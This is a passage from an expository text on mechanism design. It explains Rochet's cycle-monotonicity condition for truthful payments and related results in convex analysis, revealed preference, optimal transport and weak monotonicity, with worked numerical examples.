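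Budgets are harder to include because quasi-linear utility doesn't cover an agent who can't afford a payment. Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, built a graph on outcomes rather than types, with weights that also depend on what agents can pay. If a truthful mechanism exists, this graph has no negative cycle. The converse holds if agents can't overstate their budgets, but may fail if they can overstate them. Mu'alem also considered mechanisms without money, for which no single edge may be negative. Payments relax this condition to one on whole cycles, because a positive edge can offset a negative one in the same cycle.

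### Slopes of convex functions

The cycle condition came from pure mathematics. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. For a function of one variable, this means its slope never falls. For a function of several variables, the gradient lists how fast the function rises as each variable increases. At a kink, several gradients can fit, and the *subdifferential* is the set of all of them.

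Rockafellar (1966), in *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, worked out which collections of gradients can come from a convex function. Suppose we assign a vector y(θ) to each point θ. These vectors are gradients of some convex function exactly when, for every cycle of points θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ, θ₀, the products

(θ₁ − θ₀)·y(θ₀), (θ₂ − θ₁)·y(θ₁), …, (θ₀ − θₖ)·y(θₖ)

add up to zero or less. The products multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the results.

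Let a type θ list an agent's values for several goods, and let y(θ) list the amounts she receives and p(θ) be her payment when she reports θ. If her true type is θ and she reports θ′, her utility is θ·y(θ′) − p(θ′), which is linear in θ for a fixed report. In a truthful mechanism, each type gets the highest utility that any report offers, so utility is a maximum of linear functions of θ and is therefore convex. Reporting θ attains this maximum, so y(θ) is a gradient of the utility function at θ.

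In the running example, where the winning price is 5, an agent of type v gets utility 0 from losing and v − 5 from winning. Utility is therefore 0 for types up to 5 and rises with slope 1 above that. The slope equals the agent's allocation, which is 0 for a loser and 1 for a winner, and type 5 can either win or lose. A rule that selects types 2 and 9 but not 5 would need slopes of 1 at 2, 0 at 5 and 1 at 9, which no convex function has because a convex function's slope never decreases.

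Rockafellar also proved that the subdifferential determines the convex function up to a constant, which parallels revenue equivalence. Rochet describes his theorem as extending Rockafellar's to agents whose values need not be linear in their types. Rockafellar was visiting Paris while Rochet was working on it, and encouraged him to pursue the general case.

With several goods and allocations that vary smoothly, the condition requires symmetry as well as larger amounts for higher values. A small increase in an agent's value for apples must change her amount of pears at the same rate as a small increase in her value for pears changes her amount of apples. Rochet's 1987 note compares these symmetry requirements to the Slutsky equations, which play a similar part in consumer demand theory.

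### Revealed preference

The 1987 note also points out an analogy with revealed preference theory, in which economists use a consumer's purchases to test whether she could be maximizing some utility function. The economist knows the prices and looks for the utilities, whereas a mechanism designer knows what each type values and looks for the prices.

Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem of this field in 1967. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* (Teo and Vohra, 2003) restates it in terms of graphs. Each node is one of a consumer's purchases, and the weight of the edge from purchase i to purchase j is the cost of j's bundle minus the cost of i's, both at the prices of purchase i. If the weight is negative, the consumer could have bought j's bundle for less, so she must prefer i's. Her purchases are consistent with a utility function exactly when every cycle with negative total weight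 contains at least one edge with positive weight.

This condition is weaker than Rochet's because it allows some negative cycles. Suppose that at prices of 2 for apples and 1 for pears, a consumer spends 4 on two apples. Two pears would have cost 2, so the first edge has weight −2. Later, at prices of 1.5 and 1, she spends 2 on two pears. Two apples would have cost 3, so the second edge has weight 1. The cycle has weight −1, but her choices make sense if she had only 2 to spend the second time. The numbers that Teo and Vohra derive from shortest paths therefore include a multiplier for each purchase, which allows a dollar to matter more on one occasion than on another. Quasi-linear utility fixes every multiplier at 1, so it cannot explain why she switched to pears when apples became cheaper, and the negative cycle contradicts it.

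The sum also matters for consumers whose utility doubles when they double every quantity. *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013) shows that the test for such consumers is again cyclical monotonicity, with costs replaced by their logarithms. The purchases above fail this test. At the prices she paid, the two bundles cost 4 and 2, and the product is 8. If we swap the bundles between the two sets of prices, they cost 2 and 3, and the product is only 6.

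Afriat's theorem covers finitely many purchases. In *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps*, De Pascale and Pegon (2025) looked for a version that covers infinitely many. They replaced the sum in Rockafellar's condition with a minimum, so each cycle needs only one step that is zero or negative. They proved that a suitable utility function exists for problems with one variable, and in higher dimensions for maps that change gradually and are never zero, but not for all maps.

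### Matching and optimal transport

The same inequalities appear in *optimal transport*, which studies how to match one population with another to maximize total surplus. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (Fahli and Galichon, 2026) traces the use of cycles in this field to at least 1930, when A. N. Tolstoĭ applied a cycle criterion to cargo shipments on Soviet railways.

Suppose workers are matched with firms and each pair produces a known surplus. We can take any group of matched pairs and pass their firms around a cycle, so that each worker gets the next worker's firm. If the matching maximizes total surplus, this rotation can't increase the total. Conversely, under standard conditions, a matching that no such rotation can improve is optimal. The inequalities for these rotations also let us construct wages and profits under which no worker and firm would both prefer to leave their partners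 for each other.

Fahli and Galichon note that Rochet's condition is this one, with types in place of workers and outcomes in place of firms. An allocation rule is therefore implementable exactly when no rotation of outcomes among an agent's types increases the sum of their values. If types 2 and 9 win and type 5 loses, the sum is 11. Exchanging the outcomes of types 2 and 5 raises it by 3, to 14, which matches the negative cycle's weight of −3. The sum is a quick way to check a rule, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare, because the agent has only one of these types.

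In matching, as in auctions, the test is simpler when a single number describes each participant. If two workers can be ranked by skill and two firms by productivity, and skill is worth more at the more productive firm, comparing pairs is enough to show that the more skilled worker should go to the more productive firm. When participants on each side differ in several characteristics, there is generally no such ranking, so longer cycles must be checked too.

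### Reception

Rochet did not expect his note to attract much attention, but it received almost 600 citations in 37 years. He was surprised by how many fields used it, including the study of people's limited attention to information, and he mentions that computer scientists use it a lot. One group of computer scientists named a neural network, RochetNet, after him. It searches numerically for the most profitable way to sell several goods, and its results supported a conjecture about the best prices for up to ten goods, which mathematicians had proved only for up to six.

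The theorem fully characterizes which rules are implementable, but a designer applying it by hand has to check cycles of every length. Much of the later literature is therefore about finding additional assumptions under which short cycles are enough, as they are for agents with one-number types and two outcomes.

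## Why cycles of two reports suffice for one number and two outcomes

Rochet's condition covers cycles of every length, but if the agent either wins or loses and her type is her value for winning, checking cycles with two edges is enough. Myerson's argument leads to the same rules by constructing a price. The graph proof also shows how far that price can vary and what the result assumes about the lies an agent can tell.

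### Pairing winners with losers

The edge from v to w has weight v·(x(v) − x(w)), and x is always 0 or 1, so there are three cases. If type v wins and report w loses, the weight is v, because the agent loses the item by lying. If type v loses and report w wins, the weight is −v, because she gets the item by lying. If both win or both lose, the weight is 0, because lying doesn't change the outcome.

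An *exit* is an edge from a winning type to a losing report, and an *entry* is an edge from a losing type to a winning report. A cycle ends where it started, so it has as many exits as entries. Its weight is the sum of the winning types at which its exits start, minus the sum of the losing types at which its entries start. We can pair each exit with a different entry, in any way, so that each pair contributes a winning type minus a losing type. If every winning type is at least as high as every losing type, each pair contributes zero or more, so no cycle has negative weight.

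The cycles of two edges guarantee this ordering. If v wins and w loses, the cycle from v to w and back has weight v − w, which is negative if v is less than w. Two-cycle monotonicity therefore implies cycle monotonicity, and the payments exist by Rochet's theorem.

For example, suppose the types are 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the rule selects 5 and 9. The cycle from 2 to 9 to 3 to 5 to 2 has weight −2 + 9 − 3 + 5 = 9. We can write this as (9 − 2) + (5 − 3) or as (9 − 3) + (5 − 2), and all of these differences are positive.

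A cycle of two types can also have negative weight when a longer cycle through them has positive weight. Suppose the rule selects 3 and 9 instead. The cycle from 3 to 5 and back has weight 3 − 5 = −2, so no payments make this rule truthful. Yet the cycle from 2 to 3 to 5 to 9 to 2 has weight −2 + 3 − 5 + 9 = 5, because the large value of type 9 outweighs the −2. If a long cycle has negative weight, however, at least one of its matched pairs does too, and the two types in that pair form a negative cycle of their own.

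Those two types need not be neighbours on the long cycle, since the winning type may report a different losing type and the losing type a different winning type. The proof therefore assumes that each type can report every other type, so that edges run in both directions between every pair of nodes. This is true when agents simply submit a number, but if some edges are missing, a long cycle can be negative even when no two-cycle is.

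### Lotteries and amounts

Two-cycles are still enough if x can also be a probability or an amount of work, but the proof is longer because exits and entries no longer cancel as simply. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* contains a version of this proof, written for a weaker incentive condition, that carries over to the type graph.

Suppose x never falls as the type rises, and take three types r < s < t. An edge from t down to r weighs at least as much as two shorter steps through s:

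t·(x(t) − x(r)) ≥ t·(x(t) − x(s)) + s·(x(s) − x(r)).

On the direct edge, the high value t multiplies the whole fall in x. On the two steps, the smaller value s multiplies the second part of it. The same is true in the upward direction:

r·(x(r) − x(t)) ≥ r·(x(r) − x(s)) + s·(x(s) − x(t)).

Here the changes in x enter the weights with a minus sign. The second step multiplies its share of the change by s, which is larger than r, so the two steps together again weigh no more than the direct edge.

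Each long edge in a cycle can be replaced with steps between neighbouring types without raising the total weight. The new route returns to its starting point, so it crosses the gap between any two neighbours upward as often as downward, and its edges pair up into two-cycles. A two-cycle between neighbours s < t weighs (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)), which is not negative. The new route therefore has a non-negative weight, and so does the original cycle, which weighs at least as much.

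For example, suppose types 2, 5 and 9 win with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. The cycle from 2 to 9 to 5 to 2 has weight −2 + 4.5 + 2.5 = 5. Its only long edge, from 2 to 9, weighs −2. Replacing that edge with the steps from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 9, which weigh −1 and −2.5, lowers the total to 3.5. This is the sum of the two-cycle between 2 and 5, which weighs 1.5, and the two-cycle between 5 and 9, which weighs 2.

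With a hundred types, a designer needs to compare only 99 pairs of neighbours. The argument also works for infinitely many types, because each cycle contains only finitely many, and we can define neighbours among those.

### Removing the highest type

Another proof shortens the cycle one type at a time. Let h be the highest type on a cycle, and suppose the cycle goes from a to h to b. If we remove h and go directly from a to b, the weight falls by

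(h − a)·(x(h) − x(b)).

Neither factor is negative, since h is the highest type and x never falls as the type rises. Removing the highest type therefore never raises the weight, and we can repeat this until only a two-cycle is left. In the last example, removing type 9 lowers the weight by 7 · ½ = 3.5, from 5 to 1.5, which is the weight of the two-cycle between 2 and 5.

*Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* (Andraos and Ghossoub, 2026) uses this induction for an insurer who can't observe how risky her customers are. A higher type faces larger losses and is more averse to risk. The insurer has decided how much of each possible loss each type of customer will bear, and wants to know whether some premiums would lead every type to choose the policy meant for it. Premiums enter utility separately, so Rochet's condition applies.

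Each outcome here is a whole schedule of losses, not a single amount x. The induction still works if a higher type gains at least as much as a lower type does from switching to a policy meant for a higher type. Andraos and Ghossoub prove that this condition holds when higher types bear no more of each additional dollar of loss than lower types do.

For some standard policies, their condition is both necessary and sufficient if higher types are strictly more averse to risk. If policies differ only in the deductible, the amount a customer pays before cover starts, suitable premiums exist exactly when the deductible never rises with the type. If the insurer covers a fixed share of every loss, that share must never fall as the type rises. In one of their examples, losses go up to 100 and the share rises from 20 per cent for the lowest type to 70 per cent for the highest, so the highest type must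 pay about 34 more than the lowest. For policies with both a deductible and a cap, which can vary in two ways, they give only a sufficient condition.

### The range of possible prices

Types with the same outcome must pay the same amount, so Heydenreich and colleagues shrink the graph to an *allocation graph* with one node for each outcome. The weight of the edge from one outcome to another is the least that any type with the first outcome would give up by switching to the second.

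With two outcomes, this graph has only two nodes and two edges. The edge from winning to losing has the weight of the lowest winning type. The edge from losing to winning has minus the weight of the highest losing type. Going round once gives

lowest winning type − highest losing type,

and a longer route can only repeat this cycle. If the number is negative, the rule has no truthful payments. Otherwise, it is the width of the range of possible prices. When losers pay nothing, the price of winning can be anything from the highest losing type to the lowest winning type.

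These are the results for several rules on the types 2, 5 and 9:

| Types that win | Weight of the cycle | Possible prices when losers pay 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 to 9 |
| 5 and 9 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 and 9 | 2 − 5 = −3 | none |
| 5 | 5 − 9 = −4 | none |

The range narrows as the set of types becomes finer. Suppose the rivals report 3 and 4, values can be any whole number, and the agent loses ties. She then wins from 5 upward and loses at 4, so the price must be between 4 and 5. If values are in cents, the range is one cent wide. On an interval of types, the gap closes and only the critical value remains. (If there is no lowest winning type, the greatest lower bound of the winning types takes its place, and similarly for the losing types.)

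Sometimes the possible values form separate intervals. Suppose an agent's value lies either between 0 and 3 or between 6 and 10. If her highest rival reports 4, she wins the item exactly when her value is in the upper interval, and any price from 3 to 6 works. If the rival reports 7, the critical value lies inside the upper interval, so the price must be 7.

*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) extends this to sales of many goods in which the allocation always maximizes total value. To find the payments that earn the seller the most, the paper computes shortest paths on a graph with one node for each connected piece of the type space, plus a starting node. This graph stays small when there are few pieces, whereas an allocation graph quickly becomes too large to use because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of goods.

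### When payments are unique

In a 2009 *Econometrica* paper, Heydenreich and colleagues gave a general test for revenue equivalence: payments are unique up to a constant exactly when the distances from any outcome to any other and back add up to zero. The two-node graph is a special case. For a win-or-lose rule, this sum is the width of the price range.

If the sum is positive for some pair of outcomes, payments are not unique up to a constant, because the difference between the two outcomes' payments can reach both its upper and lower limits. Shortest-path payments reach the upper limit when one outcome is the base and the lower limit when the other is. Where payments are unique up to a constant, the constant may still depend on the other agents' reports.

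Most earlier theorems gave conditions on the type space under which every rule in some class has unique payments. The test of Heydenreich and colleagues applies to one rule at a time, which matters when some rules have unique payments and others do not. For example, if values lie between 0 and 3 or between 6 and 10, a rule with a critical value of 7 has a unique price, but a rule with a critical value of 4 does not.

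The same test shows that every implementable rule has unique payments up to a constant if there are finitely many outcomes, the type space is connected, and values change continuously with the type. The type space doesn't have to be connected for payments to be unique, however. Suppose the possible values are all the fractions between 0 and 10. This set isn't connected, because numbers such as √2 are missing, but winning and losing types still come arbitrarily close to any critical value, so the price is unique.

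With infinitely many outcomes, even an interval of types may not be enough to determine payments up to a constant. In an example from Heydenreich and colleagues, a supplier has one unit of a divisible good, and each retailer's type is the amount t she needs, at most 1. Too little costs her the size of the shortfall, and too much costs her nothing. Suppose one retailer always gets exactly what she asks for. If the supplier charges her nothing, honesty is optimal because it meets her needs. Honesty is also optimal if the supplier pays her 1 minus the amount she requests, since asking for less would raise her payment only by the size of her shortfall, and asking for more would only reduce the payment. These two payment rules don't differ by a constant. In the graph, a retailer who needs t and reports a smaller amount s gives up t − s, and one who needs s and reports t gives up nothing, so the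 distances are t − s and 0.

If the supplier instead divides the whole unit in proportion to the requests, payments are unique up to a constant. If she also gives no retailer more than they requested, uniqueness fails again, because each retailer gets exactly what they requested whenever total demand is below one unit. Mu'alem later adapted the test to agents with private budgets.

### A public yes-or-no decision

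Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge, and each resident has one value for the town with the bridge and another for the town without it. Her type is a pair of numbers. But a lie that changes the decision costs or gains her only the difference between them,

d = value with the bridge − value without it.

The edge weights are therefore d, −d and 0, and the pairing proof works with d in place of v. The proof only compares values, so d may be negative. A decision rule is implementable exactly when a resident who gets the bridge at one difference also gets it at every higher difference, with the other reports fixed.

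Two types with the same d can receive different decisions, because the cycle between them has weight d − d = 0. The resident must then pay exactly d more if the bridge is built than if it is not. So for any given reports by the others, this can happen at only one value of d.

Something similar happens when one bidder's information affects another's value. Goyal and Narayanan (2021), in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, study auctions in which each bidder has a private signal and reporting it honestly must be optimal when the others report honestly. Suppose the item's value to every bidder equals the highest signal, and the highest signal among one bidder's rivals is 6. All her signals up to 6 then give her the same value, so the rule may select her at 3 and not at 5. Above 6, a higher signal means a higher value, so her chance of winning must never fall as her signal rises,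 and it must be at least as high as at any signal up to 6.

Marchant and Mishra (2015), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, show how a reasonable-looking rule can fail the test. The rule multiplies everyone's values for each alternative and picks the one with the larger product. Suppose one resident values the town at 9 with the bridge and 1 without it. If another resident values it at 0.1 with the bridge and 1 without, the products are 0.9 and 1, so the town doesn't build the bridge. If her values are instead 1 and 2, the products are 9 and 2, so the town builds it. Her preference against the bridge has grown from 0.9 to 1, yet the decision has changed from not building to building. The cycle between her two types has weight 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so no payments make the rule truthful.

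Many other rules pass. With three or more outcomes and no restrictions on values, Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that an implementable rule under which every outcome can occur must maximize a weighted sum of the agents' values, plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. With two outcomes, a town of two residents could instead build the bridge whenever

d₁³ + d₂ ≥ 0.

Raising either difference can only favour the bridge, so the rule is monotone. Suppose the differences are 2 and −5. The sum is 2³ − 5 = 3, so the town builds. The first resident's critical value is the cube root of 5, so she pays about 1.71. The second resident could have stopped the bridge only by reporting a difference below −8. If the payment rule charges her 8 when the town doesn't build and nothing when it does, she has no reason to exaggerate, because stopping the bridge is worth only 5 to her.

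Marchant and Mishra found a general form for such rules. Each resident gets a score that rises with her own difference and never falls when someone else's difference rises. The town builds if the scores add up to more than zero, and may build or not if the total is exactly zero. They prove that a rule is implementable exactly when it has this form, provided that each resident's possible differences form an interval and that she can bring about either decision whatever the others report.

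In the proof, each resident's score is her difference minus her critical value. In the example, the scores are about 0.29 and 3. Because the scores come from the critical values, every monotone rule that meets the theorem's conditions can be written in terms of them. A majority vote among three residents is monotone and needs no payments, but the theorem doesn't cover it because one resident can't change the result when the other two agree.

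To get back to weighted sums, Marchant and Mishra add an independence condition. Roughly, the support that one set of values gives the bridge must not depend on the values for the alternative it is compared with. If values have no upper limit, the only implementable rules that satisfy this condition are those in Roberts's theorem. The cubic rule isn't one of them, because it builds the bridge when the differences are 2 and −7 and when they are 0 and 1, but not when they are 1 and −3, which is halfway between. A weighted sum that is large enough in the first two cases would also be large enough at the halfway point.

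## Pairwise monotonicity conditions in wider settings and where they fail, 1979 to 2013

When a decision has only two outcomes, checking pairs of types is enough, however complicated the types are. Mishra and Roy (2013), in *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains*, state more generally that with finitely many outcomes, a designer can ignore every cycle with more types than outcomes. On such a cycle, two types s and t must get the same outcome. An edge's weight depends on the type it leads to only through that type's outcome. We can therefore redirect the edge into s to t, and the edge into t to s, without changing the total weight, which splits the cycle into two shorter ones. If the original cycle was negative, at least one of the shorter ones is too, and we can keep splitting negative cycles until we reach one where no two types share an outcome.

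Cycles through three types may matter if there are three outcomes. Economists and computer scientists spent much of the period from 1979 to 2013 working out when they do.

### Four conditions with similar names

Suppose an agent changes her report from v to w while the others keep theirs, and the outcome changes from a to b. Write v(a) for the value that type v places on outcome a. *Weak monotonicity* requires that

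w(b) − w(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a).

When the report changes from v to w, the outcome may change from a to b only if type w favours b over a at least as much as type v does. Moving all terms of this inequality to the left-hand side gives the weight of the cycle from v to w and back, so the condition is two-cycle monotonicity on the type graph. The name "weak monotonicity" comes from Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (2003). Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, list two other names, the "2-cycle inequality" and "non-decreasing in marginal utility". The second fits auctions of identical units. If an agent gets one unit when she reports v and three when she reports w, the two extra units must be worth at least as much to type w as to type v.

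*Strong monotonicity* replaces ≥ with >, so it implies weak monotonicity. For an agent who wins or loses and whose type is her value for winning, the two conditions are equivalent when her report changes her own result, because different types have different values. They differ when her report affects only other people. Suppose one agent always loses, but her report decides which of two rivals gets the item. She values both outcomes at 0, so the rule satisfies 0 ≥ 0 but not 0 > 0. The rule is still implementable, because she gains nothing by lying.

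Roberts's condition of 1979, *positive association of differences*, applies when all the agents' types change at once. If the rule picks outcome a, and every agent's value for a then rises relative to her value for each other outcome, the rule must still pick a. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that weak monotonicity implies this condition. If the agents' types change one at a time and the outcome moves from a to b at some step, weak monotonicity requires the agent who changed to favour b over a at least as much as before. But she now favours b less, so the outcome must stay at a.

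The converse is false, even with two outcomes. Suppose each of two residents values the bridge at −1 or 1 relative to no bridge, and the town builds it exactly when the two values are equal. Both values can rise only if they go from −1 to 1, and the town builds the bridge before and after that change. When the town doesn't build, one value is already −1, so they can't both fall. The rule therefore satisfies Roberts's condition. But when one resident's value is −1, the town builds if the other's is −1 and doesn't build if it is 1, so the cycle between the other resident's two types has weight −1 − 1 = −2.

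In auctions with at least two buyers, Roberts's condition excludes no allocation rule. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that for any allocation, there is another that differs from it for only one buyer. The remaining buyers are indifferent between the two, so their preference for the first can't rise, and the condition never applies. Even an auction that awards the item to the buyer with the second-highest report satisfies it. But for a single agent who wins or loses, the condition is the same as Myerson's monotonicity.

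Roberts could use a condition this weak because he put no restrictions on values, so an agent in his model may care about every detail of the outcome, including who else gets what. With at least three outcomes in this model, the rules that satisfy his condition are exactly the implementable ones, which are the weighted sums with bonuses from his theorem. Auctions allow many more rules because buyers care only about what they get themselves. Lavi and colleagues showed that truthful rules for auctions of several goods must still be close to weighted sums if they meet a further requirement.

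*Maskin monotonicity* belongs to a different problem. In the 1970s Eric Maskin asked when a designer can build a mechanism whose every Nash equilibrium produces the outcome she wants. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only her own action. His condition concerns rankings. If the rule picks a and preferences then change, it must still pick a as long as, for each agent, every outcome she ranked no higher than a still ranks no higher than a.

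An agent who places any positive value on winning ranks it above losing, so if payments aren't part of the outcome, the only auctions that satisfy Maskin's condition are those in which positive reports never affect who wins. The second-price auction violates the condition even when payments are included. Suppose an agent of type 9 beats rivals at 4 and 7 and pays 7. If the second rival's value falls to 6, every outcome that rival ranked no higher than losing still ranks no higher, so Maskin's condition requires the outcome to stay the same. But the winner's price falls to 6. A strategyproof mechanism can therefore violate Maskin's condition, so the condition isn't a test for whether truthful payments exist.

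### A negative cycle of three types

Weak monotonicity is necessary for truthful payments but not always sufficient, as Bikhchandani and colleagues showed with an example of three types. A simpler example has three types and three outcomes, both numbered 1 to 3. Each type gets the outcome with its own number and values it at 0. It values the next outcome at 1 and the previous one at −2, with outcome 1 following outcome 3.

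| Type | Value of outcome 1 | Value of outcome 2 | Value of outcome 3 | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

An agent who reports the next type gains 1, so that edge has weight −1. An agent who reports the previous type loses 2, so that edge has weight 2. Every two-cycle has one edge of each kind, so its weight is 1. But the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 to 1 has weight −3. To deter the misreports in this cycle, outcome 2 must cost at least 1 more than outcome 1, outcome 3 at least 1 more than outcome 2, and outcome 1 at least 1 more than outcome 3.

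The agent's type in this example is a single number, 1, 2 or 3, but there is no fixed order of outcomes in which a higher type always gains more from moving up. Andelman and Mansour likewise warn that weak monotonicity alone is not enough for single-parameter agents in general. The standard result requires the number to enter utility in a particular way, as it does when the number is the value of winning.

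### Convex sets of types

Suppose the agent in this example could also have the average of the three types. This fourth type values every outcome at −1/3, so she is indifferent among them. If the rule gives her outcome 1, it violates weak monotonicity, because type 3 gets outcome 3 but prefers outcome 1 by a margin of 1, and the cycle between the two types therefore has weight −1. In the same way, comparing her with type 1 rules out outcome 2, and comparing her with type 2 rules out outcome 3. Since the rule must give her one of the three outcomes, no weakly monotone rule on the larger set of types can give the original three types the outcomes in the table.

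Gui, Müller and Vohra (2004), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, turned this idea into a general method. They suppose that the graph has a negative cycle but no negative two-cycle. From the inequalities around the long cycle, they construct a new type. For each outcome on the cycle, the new type's value for the next outcome minus its value for the current one is greater than the same difference for some type that already gets the next outcome. Weak monotonicity then rules out giving the new type any outcome on the cycle, and similar inequalities rule out the remaining outcomes. If the new type belongs to the type set, this is a contradiction, because the mechanism must give it some outcome, so the long cycle can't be negative.

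The hard part is showing that the new type belongs to the set. This is obvious if an agent may have any values. Gui and colleagues also proved it for sets in which every value lies between 0 and 1, where the first attempt at constructing the type can produce a value outside those limits. They covered auctions of several different goods and auctions of identical units in which each additional unit is worth no more than the last.

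Bikhchandani and colleagues proved similar theorems in 2006 for agents whose preferences have a partly known order. For instance, a bidder who can throw away unwanted goods never values a bundle less than part of it. Weak monotonicity is enough if the type set contains every list of non-negative values that fits the order. It's also enough for identical units when the value of each extra unit can lie anywhere between zero and some limit, whether or not those values must diminish.

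For identical units, the payments extend the critical value. Apart from some ties at the edges of the type set, the price of the third unit is the lowest value placed on it by any type that receives exactly three units. Suppose the lowest value for the first unit is 4 among types that receive exactly one, and the lowest value for the second is 3 among types that receive exactly two. Then one unit costs 4 and two cost 7.

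Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that a connected type set isn't enough. They took the three types from their earlier example and added all the types on the straight lines between them, forming the sides of a triangle. A rule on these sides can be weakly monotone and still have no truthful payments. The type that would expose the contradiction lies inside the triangle, so it isn't in the set.

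A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a filled triangle is convex but its outline is not. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that every weakly monotone rule is implementable if the types form a convex set, the number of outcomes is finite and the rule uses no lotteries. Their theorem covers the earlier cases without a separate argument for each kind of auction.

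Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability* (2010), extended the theorem to rules that use finitely many different lotteries. Their result also requires only the *closure* of the type set to be convex. The closure adds every point that types in the set come arbitrarily close to. The fractions between 0 and 10 therefore qualify, because their closure is the whole interval from 0 to 10.

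Their proof, in the *Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*, starts from the region of types to which weak monotonicity would allow each outcome. For rules without lotteries, suppose one type z lies in all these regions at once. Then a price of z(a) for each outcome a makes the rule truthful. An agent of type t who gets a satisfies

t(a) − t(b) ≥ z(a) − z(b)

for every other outcome b, which says that she prefers a at its price to b at its price. In the win-or-lose case, z is simply an agent whose value is the critical value.

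If no type lies in all the regions, a straight cut can divide the type set into two convex parts on which the problem is simpler, with fewer outcomes or fewer overlaps. Repeating this eventually gives suitable payments on every part. To join two parts, we shift the utilities on one side of the cut to match the other, which is possible because they can differ only by a constant where the parts meet. Types on a straight line across the cut again have an order, so the one-number argument shows that no type on one side gains by reporting a type on the other.

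In *Characterizing Implementable Allocation Rules in Multi-dimensional Environments*, Berger, Muller and Naeemi (2017) made the connection to the one-number case more explicit. They considered convex type sets, finitely many outcomes, and values that change continuously with the type but needn't be linear. They proved that a rule is implementable exactly when it is implementable on every one-dimensional subset of the types. When values are linear, weak monotonicity is enough on each line, so Saks and Yu's theorem follows.

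Cuff, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Dominant strategy implementation with a convex product space of valuations*, studied type sets in which each value can vary over its own interval independently of the others. Under a mild further condition, a rule is implementable exactly when every two-cycle between outcomes has weight zero. When the type is one number, zero weight means that the price range is a single critical value.

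### Infinitely many outcomes

Convexity is no longer enough if a rule can use infinitely many lotteries. Suppose an agent values an apple at s and a pear at t, each anywhere between 0 and 1. She gets the apple with probability t and the pear with probability 1 − s. For any two types, the product of the change in s and the change in t appears in the two-cycle's weight once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every two-cycle therefore has weight zero, so the rule is weakly monotone.

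The types (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the value of the apple first, form a cycle. Type (0, 0) values neither fruit, so the edge for reporting (1, 0) has weight 0. Type (1, 0) gets nothing if she is honest but would get the apple for certain by reporting (0, 1), so that edge has weight −1. Type (0, 1) gets the pear for certain whether she reports honestly or reports (0, 0), so the last edge has weight 0. The cycle has weight −1, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

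Müller and colleagues require honesty to be optimal only on average over the other agents' reports. Because an agent doesn't know those reports, even a rule without lotteries looks like a lottery to her. They show that on convex type sets with values linear in the type, weak monotonicity becomes sufficient when *path independence* is added. As an agent's type changes, her utility must change at a rate given by what she receives, and path independence requires the total change between two types to be the same along every route through the type set.

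The apple and pear rule violates this condition. Suppose her values rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the apple's value rises first, she has no chance of the apple while its value rises and no chance of the pear while the pear's value rises, so her utility should stay the same. If the pear's value rises first, she is certain to get the pear while its value rises and the apple while the apple's value rises, so her utility should rise by 2. No utility function can satisfy both requirements. Types with one number never have this problem because there is only one route between two points on a line.

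### Type sets with gaps

Ashlagi and colleagues also proved a partial converse to Saks and Yu's theorem. If a type set has at least two dimensions and its closure is not convex, then some rule on it with finitely many outcomes satisfies weak monotonicity but is not implementable. The rule may have to use lotteries, including ones whose probabilities add up to less than one.

Because the theorem requires at least two dimensions, it doesn't rule out gaps in a one-dimensional set, where all types lie on a single line. For example, weak monotonicity is sufficient when the possible values are 2, 5 and 9, or when they are all the numbers from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 10, although neither set is convex.

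When probabilities must add up to one, adding the same amount to an agent's value for every outcome never changes what she gains by lying. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore shift each type so that its values add up to zero, and apply the test to the shifted set. With two outcomes, the shifted types always lie on a line, even if the original types were pairs of numbers. The same reduction turned a resident's two values for the town into one difference. With three outcomes, the shifted types can fill a plane, and if the set has a gap, a rule can satisfy the pairwise condition but violate cycle monotonicity.

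In two dimensions, the construction starts with a plane with the inside of a triangle removed. Extending each side of the triangle in one direction, like the blades of a pinwheel, divides the rest of the plane into three regions, and each region has its own outcome. With suitably chosen outcomes, every pair of types passes the test, but any three types, one on each extension, can form a negative cycle.

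For a general type set with a gap, Ashlagi and colleagues find three types whose triangle contains part of the gap, then fit a small pinwheel into the gap so that each type lies on one of the pinwheel's extended sides. In three or more dimensions, they need a different construction. On the surface of a sphere, for example, any loop around the hollow centre can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, so a simple loop cannot produce the contradiction.

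Ashlagi and colleagues show that every such type set has at least one monotone rule that is not implementable, though other monotone rules on it may be. The converse can fail for deterministic rules, which use no lotteries. They cite examples, by Vohra and by Mu'alem and Schapira, of nonconvex sets with several dimensions on which every monotone deterministic rule is implementable. Their theorem does cover one important set, that of buyers for whom goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. Weak monotonicity is therefore not a sufficient test for every rule on this set.

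### A private set of acceptable outcomes

Nisan's definition can reduce the outcomes to two only because it assumes everyone knows which outcomes count as a win for each agent. Mishra and Roy dropped this assumption. An agent in their model still values every acceptable outcome at v and every other outcome at 0, but both v and the set of acceptable outcomes are private. For instance, an employer hiring through a matching service may be the only one who knows which candidates have the skills it needs.

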